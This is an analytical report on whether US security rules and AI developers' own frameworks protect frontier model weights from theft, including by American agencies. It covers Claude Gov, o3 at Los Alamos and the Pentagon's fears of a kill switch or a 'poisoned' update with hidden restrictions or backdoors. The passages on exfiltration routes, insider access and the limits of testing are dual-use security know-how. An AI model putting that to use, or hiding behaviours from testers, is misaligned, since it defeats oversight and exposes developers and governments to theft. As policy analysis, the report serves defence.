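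DISA requires a provider to be able to isolate a federal customer's data so that authorized officials can examine it without the provider's involvement, or else to give them a complete forensic copy. The rule is meant for investigating misconduct by people with access to government information, and it does not cover a supplier's weights. But it would still interest a security planner who counts the home government as a possible attacker, because it obliges the provider to maintain the kind of compliance access that worried RAND, and a model might be stored in the same environment.

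The other requirement is that the NSA evaluate and approve a cloud provider's own key management service before a military customer can use it. In an evaluation, which takes at least three months, the NSA learns details of the provider's architecture that are not public and works out how an attacker could use its weaknesses to reach the keys. This is valuable defensive work, but it also gives the agency a close understanding of how a major cloud company protects its customers' secrets. DISA expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, so some of that understanding would probably apply to the data centers where developers keep their other models. There is no evidence that the NSA has used what it learned in an evaluation against those data centers.

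### Claude in a contractor's cloud

When Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with AWS, they said customers would use Claude with Amazon SageMaker, a managed machine-learning service. DISA's rules apply to every company in a chain like this. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, on partners' platforms.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

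It is less clear who could have copied the weights. A managed service can let people use a model without opening the files that contain it, and a license can forbid copying. But a computer normally has to hold the weights unencrypted in memory while it runs the model, so someone with enough control over the machine can usually read them. Specialized hardware can make this much harder. It is not known whether AWS or Palantir used such hardware for Claude.

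The logs also stay with other organizations. Under DISA's rules, the military owns the data that its users create, and the cloud provider owns most of the operating records but must share some of them with the military. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gives them, and the monitor cannot block anything. If an administrator had copied the model, Anthropic would have needed someone else to notice and report it.

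### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

A government that runs its own machine does not need a cloud company. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, part of the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, has the best-known example, a supercomputer called Venado with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a plan to work with Microsoft to deploy one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

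Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025. On August 28, the laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers would use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

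Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier announced a plan to "install" the models on Venado. That wording and the classified network make it very likely that the weights are physically on the machine and that Venado does not send prompts to OpenAI's commercial servers. The August announcement does not mention encryption keys, logs or any right to copy or modify the model. OpenAI may have encrypted the files or put its own staff on site. But the laboratory controls the building, the network and the hardware, so it is better placed than any outside customer to get around such measures.

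A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, so the people with direct access to the machine may be Triad's employees rather than the government's.

OpenAI was later more careful with the Pentagon, providing its models for classified work only through the cloud. Anthropic had also deployed models in the national laboratories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models there and on the government's classified networks.

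### What a developer can see or change after delivery

In early 2026 the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a court declaration that this was possible. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company does not maintain "any back door or remote 'kill switch'". He also said that Anthropic's staff could not log into a Pentagon system, and that the company could provide an update only if the government and the cloud provider both approved it.

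In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's claim that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the Pentagon offered no evidence against it. The court also accepted that a deployed Claude model is static. It does not learn from its users or gradually get worse, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

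The Pentagon's concern then moved to new versions of Claude. On March 17 Emil Michael, its technology chief, warned in a declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" new version. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas also set aside the kill switch and said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

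The second worry, that a new version could contain limits the customer has not discovered, is harder to dismiss on technical grounds because developers train a model's refusals into its weights before delivery. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, disputed a claim that Claude might hide such "red line" restrictions, replying that Anthropic could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That answers the fear of tampering after delivery but does little to address what Anthropic might train into the next model.

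Testing is the main protection against a poisoned update. Before approving each new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud providers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They should catch a model that refuses much more often than its predecessor, but are less likely to catch a behavior that appears only in rare situations nobody thought to test. The district court observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and it rejected this risk as grounds for singling out Anthropic.

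Anthropic also has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude and no technical means of enforcing its usage limits, which is why the court described those limits as "purely contractual". The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Amodei could have had other reasons for giving that answer, but it matches what Anthropic had told the courts. If a company can't tell whether its model contributed to a strike, it probably can't detect whether someone has copied the model.

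OpenAI says it has kept more control because its 2026 agreement provides for a safety stack and cleared OpenAI employees. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo that the court quotes, but this is weak evidence because he was attacking a rival that had just won the work Anthropic was losing. OpenAI's arrangement is feasible in principle, since DISA's rules allow a supplier's cleared staff to work inside an IL6 system. But those employees may not be free to tell uncleared colleagues, including the people responsible for OpenAI's security, what they see.

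### Would a government with its own copy still have a reason to break in?

The US government has little reason to steal a model it already has on its own systems. An agency with full control of the machine could run the model without the developer's knowledge and might be able to retrain it to remove refusals. If an official wanted to misuse Claude, the copy in Palantir's cloud would have been a much easier target than Anthropic's own servers, so hardening those servers would not have helped.

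The government gets only the versions that a developer delivers, and these soon become outdated. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the company announced Mythos, a new model it was releasing to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. The government wanted Mythos even though it already had Claude on its classified networks. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaboration. The NSA and NASA began deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

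The Mythos episode supports both sides of the argument. Having an older model evidently did not stop the government from wanting a better one. But officials got the better one by asking, even during a bitter lawsuit, and a government that can get new models by agreement has less reason to risk stealing them. When the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's usage limits removed, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and there is no public sign that it considered a break-in.

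A delivered model also leaves out most of what a developer knows, including the training code, the training data and the research that will go into later models. The Pentagon's fears about Claude give it a possible reason to want these. In his memo justifying the action against Anthropic, Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Testing a finished model can't fully settle whether it contains them, and an agency that took the concern seriously would want to know how Anthropic had trained the model. The agency could demand an inspection as a condition of the contract. If the developer refused, the agency could get the information only from the developer's systems and staff.

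A copy of the model on a classified network also doesn't contain other customers' data, including their conversations. Claude and ChatGPT have users all over the world, and some of them are bound to interest American intelligence agencies. That gives the agencies a reason to want access, but not necessarily to enter covertly, because the government can seek some of these records under surveillance law, as it can with an email provider.

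One agency's copy of the weights is not automatically available to the rest of the government. The o3 model at Los Alamos serves three nuclear laboratories. An intelligence agency that wanted to use it would need the Department of Energy's cooperation and perhaps a new agreement with OpenAI, and asking for either would reveal its interest. A copy held by another department might therefore be of little use for an operation that an agency wanted to hide from both the developer and the rest of the government.

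## Which attackers do federal security rules tell a supplier to defend against?

Federal agencies set security rules for the companies that hold their data, and each set of rules is in effect a threat model written by the customer. AI developers mainly encounter two programs. FedRAMP authorizes cloud services to hold federal data, and Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how contractors protect the Pentagon's unclassified information on their own computers. Both programs exist to protect the government's information, so they protect a developer's model weights only where the weights share a system with that information. Neither requires a supplier to plan for an intrusion by an American agency.

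### FedRAMP

FedRAMP authorizes a particular cloud service, not the company that sells it. The provider draws a boundary around the computers, software and staff that handle federal data. An independent assessor tests the defenses inside that boundary, and a federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A developer's research systems and training clusters are normally outside the boundary.

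The protection a service needs depends on how much harm a failure would do to the government. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, an agency estimates the harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data. Limited harm calls for the Low baseline, serious harm for Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm for High. The value of the provider's own property doesn't affect the choice of baseline. An agency that uses a chatbot only to draft public notices could reasonably choose Low, even if the model cost $200 million to train and would be dangerous if stolen.

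Each baseline is a selection from NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls. Under the catalog's fifth revision, the Low baseline has 156 controls, Moderate has 323 and High has 410. Typical controls include screening staff, limiting each account to the access its user needs, encrypting data and logging what people do.

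The catalog's abstract lists the threats as hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence entities and privacy risks. An American agency's break-in at a supplier would presumably count as a hostile attack, but the only intelligence services on the list are foreign.

FedRAMP announced 20x, a faster route, in March 2025. It replaces much of the paperwork with security measures that software can check repeatedly, and providers don't need a federal agency to sponsor them. That August, the program began giving priority to AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely. 20x covers anything likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal information. This arguably includes the weights of a model that serves federal users, because tampering with them would corrupt the model's answers. An unreleased model that no agency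 uses would be much harder to include.

AI developers first reached federal customers mostly through cloud companies' authorizations. By mid-2025, agencies could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud, and Claude through Amazon's or Google's, all at the High baseline. Google could offer Gemini through its own authorized cloud. When a developer relies on a host, the assessor examines the host's service and has no reason to visit the developer. The security of Anthropic's own servers, for example, did not affect Amazon's authorization.

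### CMMC's three levels

CMMC applies to contractors' own systems. The Pentagon established it in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Its levels depend on the information a contractor handles. Federal Contract Information is material not meant for the public that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is more sensitive information that a company creates or holds for the government and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be safeguarded.

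| Level | Protects | Requirements | Planned check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal Contract Information | 15 basic safeguards | Company assesses itself every year | In force |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | Company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Certain CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Pentagon assessors | Suspended |

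NIST derived the 110 requirements mainly from the parts of FedRAMP's control catalog that concern confidentiality. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that contractors must follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171 even though NIST has since published Revision 3. If a contractor puts covered information in an outside company's cloud, that cloud must meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline.

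Level 3 addresses the attackers most like those that worry AI developers. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against an "advanced persistent threat", an attacker with sophisticated expertise and large resources who keeps trying over a long period. In RAND's terms, this is roughly an OC4 attacker or above. NIST's definition doesn't mention nationality, so it fits an American intelligence agency as well as a Chinese one.

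The Pentagon selected 24 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 for Level 3. These include a 24-hour security operations center, regular searches for intruders already inside, and penetration tests at least once a year. The Pentagon left out dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive operation. Dual authorization would be one of the more useful protections for model weights, since it would prevent a single bribed or coerced employee from copying them.

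### The suspension of outside checks

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended most of the independent checking in CMMC by halting Phase 2 and every later milestone. Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 would have expanded the use of outside assessors a year later, and Phase 3 would have added Level 3. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) notes that contractors must still meet the 110 requirements if their contracts include them. The Pentagon says it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

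The Pentagon's reasons for the pause were cost, a shortage of assessors and the burden on smaller companies, none of which implies that state-backed hackers have become less dangerous. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in September that more than half of the respondents to a request for comments supported the pause (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She said that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures only one moment. She also complained that CMMC was all about data and contained nothing on making factory production lines resilient.

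Davies was talking about manufacturers, but a similar complaint applies to AI developers, who can handle every government file correctly and still have their most valuable product stolen.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that a Pentagon task force had since outlined short- and medium-term changes. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security vendor Hive Systems, lists clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The Pentagon had not approved any of these changes.

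### Which countries do the rules name?

The Pentagon's procurement rules name countries when they restrict what the department may buy. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a 2026 rewrite of its information security and supply chain rules, bans certain telecommunications equipment from nuclear and homeland defense missions. For that ban, it defines a "covered foreign country" as China or Russia. It also bars contracts with Chinese military companies.

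The part of the rewrite on safeguarding information describes the information to protect and the systems that hold it, and doesn't limit the duty to hackers from any particular country. A contractor would break the same requirement by leaving its systems open to an American intruder as to a Russian one. So the rules don't exclude intrusions by the US government, but they give a supplier no reason to consider them separately.

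The same text defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" could sabotage or subvert a government system. In that threat model, the supplier is a route by which someone might attack the Pentagon, and an attack by the Pentagon on its supplier would be out of scope.

### When do a developer's weights count?

Whether these rules protect a model depends on what information it contains and where the developer keeps it. Contractors often set up a separate "enclave" for government information, partly to limit how much of the company they have to assess. A developer that does this sensibly would keep its research cluster out of the enclave, which would also leave its newest weights outside CMMC.

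Training a model on government data could change how it must be protected. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a version fine-tuned on CUI might need protection as CUI, though the original model would not.

If a developer built a model specifically for the Pentagon, the model's weights could plausibly count as Federal Contract Information, which the Department of War says includes nonpublic information "generated for the Government under a contract". But if no other rules applied, the developer's obligations would be modest, because Level 1 has only 15 requirements and the company assesses its own compliance.

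A general-purpose model that a developer built with its own money for its own customers fits neither definition. Its weights may be far more valuable than anything the Pentagon sent the company, but CMMC would protect them only if they were on the same system as government information.

### Do the $200 million agreements carry these duties?

The four awards of 2025 are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The safeguarding section of the 2026 rewrite applies to "contracts and subcontracts", so security duties bind a developer only if it and the government write them into the agreement.

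Some agreements probably did include CMMC terms. When the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, it told both contracting officers and "agreements officers," who handle other transactions, to remove requirements for outside assessment, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. This doesn't show that the four AI agreements had such terms, and Biddle's reporting on the redacted agreements describes no security clauses.

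Ordinary contracts can also lack the Pentagon's main cyber incident clause. The clause goes into every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. A developer might argue that this exception covers an unmodified commercial model, though the argument would be weaker for Claude Gov, which is custom-built.

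A main contractor must pass the clause on to a subcontractor if the work involves covered defense information or operationally critical support. Anthropic supplied the model used in Palantir's cloud but could not see the military's prompts there. If Anthropic never handled covered information in that work, Palantir may have had little reason to include the clause, and the Pentagon's security rules may therefore not have applied to Anthropic's own servers.

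### What happens after a break-in

The incident clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Pentagon's supplement to federal procurement rules. The 2026 rewrite left it essentially unchanged, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, and the CMMC suspension doesn't affect it. It applies when a contractor discovers an incident that affects a covered system, the defense information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support. Under *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the contractor must then:

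1. Review its systems for evidence that the intruder compromised covered defense information.
2. Report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it.
3. Send any malicious software that it finds and isolates to the Defense Cyber Crime Center, a Pentagon office.
4. Keep images (complete copies) of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can ask for them.
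5. Give the Pentagon, on request, access to further information or equipment that it needs for a forensic analysis.

These requirements are reasonable if the intruder is foreign. The Pentagon can compare break-ins at many suppliers, recognize a group it has seen before and work out which of its own secrets have leaked. Its rules also encourage honest reporting, because under *Subpart 204.73*, which sets out the policy behind the clause, a reported incident is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate.

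The arrangement works less well if the intruder might be a US agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a developer that found traces of an unidentified intruder could send the evidence to the department behind the intrusion. The developer would still have to report it, because the clause defines a compromise as disclosure to "unauthorized persons" and makes no exception for US agencies. The clause does not require the Pentagon to tell the developer who was responsible.

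The forensic provisions also give the government a lawful way to examine a supplier's systems. If an affected server held model weights as well as military data, a full image of the server would normally include the weights. The Pentagon could request that image without a warrant because the developer had agreed to the clause.

The Pentagon gets that access only after the contractor reports an incident, and it can demand additional material only if a forensic analysis requires it. The government must also protect a contractor's proprietary information against unauthorized use or release. But the clause permits release outside the Pentagon for several purposes, including counterintelligence investigations and national security. The Pentagon can also hire support contractors for forensic analysis and damage assessment, so outside companies may handle some of the material. Even a security planner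 who trusted the Pentagon completely would want to keep an AI company's weights off any system the clause covers, because every additional copy gives a thief another target.

There is no public case of the Pentagon using the clause to obtain an AI developer's weights, and officials would have easier ways to get them.

### The AI security provision for fiscal 2026

In Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules and CMMC, so that it binds contractors "developing, deploying, storing, or hosting" AI for the department, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

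The list of risks includes insiders and theft. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), a summary by an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, mentions insider threats, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and adversarial tampering. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, adds "theft of systems and data" and says the rules would encourage vendors to protect against model theft. Weights are the central part of an AI system, so a framework that ignored them would hardly satisfy a requirement to address theft of systems.

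Unlike CMMC, the framework would treat the model itself as something to protect. It would still start from the customer's interests, since its purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from the AI it uses. An adversary who steals a military model's weights can study the model and may find ways to fool it. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to require protection for models it has bought, but a much weaker reason to require it for models it has never acquired.

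Congress also requires the Pentagon to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. ARI says the framework must also account for the risk of security measures slowing progress.

Section 6601 of the same act is more explicit about attackers. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by "nation-state adversaries", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. That phrase almost certainly excludes the United States. The guidance could still be very useful to a developer worried about American intrusion, because many of the techniques would be the same, though the developer would have to keep in mind that a US intelligence agency wrote it.

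Congress makes similar assumptions in its other work on the subject. A Senate bill published on GovInfo covers attempts to steal model weights and separately mentions attempts by "a foreign adversary" to obtain sensitive AI information, including through insiders. Experts also mostly see the federal government as an ally. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage of AI. They also favored closer partnerships between the government and AI companies.

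### How far has the Pentagon carried it out?

The Pentagon does not appear to have turned Section 1513 into a working requirement. In September 2026, Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* reviewed the latest revision of the Pentagon's information security rules. The changes concerned Chinese companies, lobbyists, drones and the personal data of Pentagon employees, and none added AI security standards. The framework was also meant to become part of CMMC, which was under review. The Pentagon could still be drafting the framework or using parts of it in individual agreements, but developers did not yet have a general rule to follow.

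Section 1512, a related provision, had firmer deadlines. It required a security policy for the Pentagon's AI by June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment, and a report to Congress by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The report was still pending in early August, when Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as an opportunity to identify gaps and ask for more powers. The article also noted that the administration was trying to move faster and cut bureaucracy while keeping security requirements. A delay to Section 1513 would not be surprising, because it would add requirements to a program that the Pentagon had suspended for being too burdensome.

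A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### An American agency seeks unreleased weights

Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented developer from earlier, sells one model to federal agencies through an authorized cloud and has a separate Pentagon contract with the incident clause. It keeps military documents in an enclave. Its newest model is unreleased, and the weights are on a research cluster that holds no government information. An American intelligence agency wants those weights and would prefer to get them without asking Fernhill.

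| Rule | Must Fernhill defend the new weights? | What access does the rule give the government? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | No, because they are outside the authorized service | Security evidence about that service |
| CMMC Level 2 | No, because the cluster holds no CUI | Possible Pentagon assessment of the enclave |
| CMMC Level 3 | No, for the same reason, and the Pentagon has suspended it | None while it is suspended |
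| Incident clause | No, unless the cluster is also a covered system | Images and equipment after an incident that the clause covers |
| Section 1513 | Probably not, since the Pentagon hasn't acquired the model | Unclear until the Pentagon writes the rules |

These rules do not require Fernhill to prevent the agency from breaking directly into the cluster. Fernhill may not have to report the break-in either, because the intruder touched no government information and did not affect Fernhill's work for the military. The same would be true if the intruder were Chinese. The weights are exposed because the rules focus on government data, not because American agencies have special permission.

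Suppose Fernhill's engineers copied the new weights into the enclave to test them on military documents. The 110 requirements would then apply to the system holding that copy, and Fernhill would be legally required to defend it against every unauthorized person. But if anyone broke into the enclave, the rules would also let the Pentagon ask for images of the affected machines, and the government might obtain the weights that way.

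None of these rules authorizes the agency to break in. They also don't replace the warrants, surveillance directives and other legal powers that could compel Fernhill to hand something over.

### Don't the same controls stop any intruder?

Meeting these requirements makes a company harder for anyone to break into, because multifactor authentication and encryption work the same way no matter who employs the intruder. Companies also tend to reuse what they build. A developer that sets up a good monitoring team for its military enclave will probably have the same people watch its research systems, even though no federal rule requires it. Defense work could therefore make a developer harder for its own government to break into, without anyone intending it.

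This reply is right about most of the controls, but whether it holds depends on how capable the attacker is. CMMC Level 2 protects only unclassified information and falls far short of RAND's SL5. Its 110 requirements might slow an operation in RAND's top class, OC5, or make it easier to detect, but they were not designed to keep one out. Without outside assessors, it is also harder to know whether a company has met them.

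A few controls help much more against foreign attackers than against American ones. For instance, cloud staff with security clearances are less likely to be working for the Chinese government. But a Pentagon agency conducts many of the background investigations for those clearances, which collect details of people's debts, relationships and foreign contacts. An American agency trying to recruit an insider might find those records useful, although privacy laws restrict how it may use them.

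Detection has a similar weakness because several Level 3 requirements depend on threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers' methods and the traces they leave. The US government is one of the best sources of threat intelligence on state attackers, but it has little reason to publish the signs of its own operations. To catch an American intruder, a developer would need to look for unusual behavior in its own systems, such as a large data transfer at an odd hour, instead of relying on lists of known foreign tools.

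## Whom do the developers' own documents name as attackers, and did that change after the contracts?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will handle dangerous capabilities and protect its model weights. None of these frameworks named the US government as a potential intruder, either before the Pentagon contracts or in the main versions that followed. Anthropic did change how it treated states in general. It excluded most state attackers from its commitments in 2024, excluded more of them in 2025, and in 2026 began recommending that the industry defend against the strongest states.

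### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the announcement, it gave the example of "terrorists or state actors" using a model to create bioweapons. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. For ASL-3, one level above what Claude needed at the time, Anthropic planned to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide "some defense against state-level attackers", without distinguishing between states.

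Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on October 15, 2024, was much more exact about attackers than the earlier policy. ASL-3 security now had to withstand activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing. A footnote also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced.

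Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, without naming any country. The exclusion would therefore cover an American operation against Anthropic as well as Chinese and Russian ones.

Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm that the model would not add much to these attackers' ability to do harm. The main danger behind ASL-3 was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from such help, and this is at least as true of the United States as of China. But the argument covers only the harms Anthropic was measuring. Surveillance was not among the dangers that triggered ASL-3, and a government that wanted an unrestricted model for surveillance could gain a lot from stealing one.

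Anthropic's first announced military sale, its partnership with Palantir, came a few weeks after version 2.0 excluded state attackers. The two companies were probably already negotiating when version 2.0 came out.

On May 14, 2025, two months before its Pentagon award, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standard no longer covered state-compromised insiders, even unskilled ones, or "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

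Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its version history. It explained that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For a company worried about its own government, though, the change is more than minor. An American agency can approach employees in the United States more easily than a foreign service can, and it might need only one well-placed employee to steal the weights.

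The release of Claude Opus 4 is a likelier explanation for the change than the coming Pentagon award. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 later that month, so it was about to have to meet the standard for the first time. That gave it an obvious reason to remove the requirements that were hardest to satisfy, whoever its customers were.

Readers also disagreed about whether the new wording covers cloud companies. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that Anthropic still had to defend against staff and executives at its cloud hosts. A commenter who referred to "our RSP", and so apparently worked at Anthropic, replied that the May update put this scenario out of scope. The commenter also doubted that executives at these companies would approve stealing from a partner. If careful readers disagree about whether the policy covers Amazon, it is hard to infer much from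 the fact that it doesn't mention the NSA.

### Defenses that also stop excluded attackers

In its report on putting ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic described the exclusions more broadly than in the policy. The report put "nation-state attackers" and advanced persistent threats out of scope but kept "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in scope.

The same report describes more than 100 new security controls, and several would hinder the attackers that Anthropic had excluded. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. This resembles the dual authorization that the Pentagon left out of CMMC Level 3. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would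 slow copying and give Anthropic time to notice, even if an intruder already controlled much of the network. The company described these limits as preliminary.

At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range in its policy. Anthropic was adding security measures that would slow an American team as well as a foreign one, but said it did not promise to stop either.

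The 2024 and 2025 policies mention American intelligence agencies as advisers rather than attackers. Anthropic said it would align where appropriate with existing guidance on AI security, including a document by the NSA, the FBI, the British agency GCHQ and other allied bodies. This is ordinary practice, since the NSA has a defensive role. We can't tell from this whether Anthropic's engineers also consider the NSA a potential intruder.

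### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, the week its dispute with the Pentagon peaked. Its stated reason, which was unrelated to the military, was that the overall danger depends on every developer, so one company's pause could let less careful companies set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

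The list of included and excluded attackers is gone. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the recommended defense depends on what a model can do:

- If a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against individuals and small teams, including "opportunistic theft" of weights.
- If it can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, developers should guard against well-resourced teams.
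- If it can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, developers should be able to argue that theft would not help even teams "backed by top-tier states" cause a catastrophe.

States come into scope at the last stage because Anthropic worries there about fast progress that could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, and a state with a stolen model would be well placed to do both. In 2024, Anthropic had excluded states because they would gain little from a model that helped amateurs build weapons. The choice of attackers seems to follow from the choice of harms, which explains the changes fairly well without reference to defense contracts.

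Anthropic still doesn't say which states are "top-tier". The United States clearly qualifies on ability, so the recommendation seems to cover American agencies without naming them. But it exempts developers from defending their weights against actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If the US government created such a regime and made its own agencies subject to it, Anthropic could stop counting them as attackers. No such regime exists, and it is unclear whether Anthropic meant the exemption to cover governments or only rival developers.

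The recommendation is also weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic expects it to require security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which is not meant to stop a top-tier state's highest-priority operations. Anthropic does not promise to reach even SL4 itself. It plans to pursue "moonshot" research into protection against "the world's best-resourced attackers", and had launched those projects by April 2026.

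In a public document, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models restrict what employees can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". It appears to count its own chief executive as a possible source of catastrophic misuse, but it does not name any government, foreign or American, as one.

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI published its first framework on December 18, 2023, about three weeks before it removed its ban on military use. OpenAI (2023) promised security strong enough "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning the unauthorized copying of a model out of the company's systems, but didn't specify in that commitment who might do the copying. The framework mentions Russian disinformation groups as people who might use a model to work faster, not as people who might steal one.

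When OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it had a partnership with Anduril but no direct Pentagon award. In the new version, OpenAI promises protection against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that could include anybody. It requires staff to maintain detailed threat models that map weaknesses and ways of attacking them, but it doesn't publish these models. It also aligns its security with established standards, including FedRAMP and NIST's control catalog.

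At least one outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected to this vagueness and asked the company to discuss which actors it planned to withstand and which it did not, using Anthropic's policy as the model. The comparison is fair because Anthropic's exclusions at least made clear that the promised defense did not cover targeted state operations, whereas almost any level of security could satisfy OpenAI's wording.

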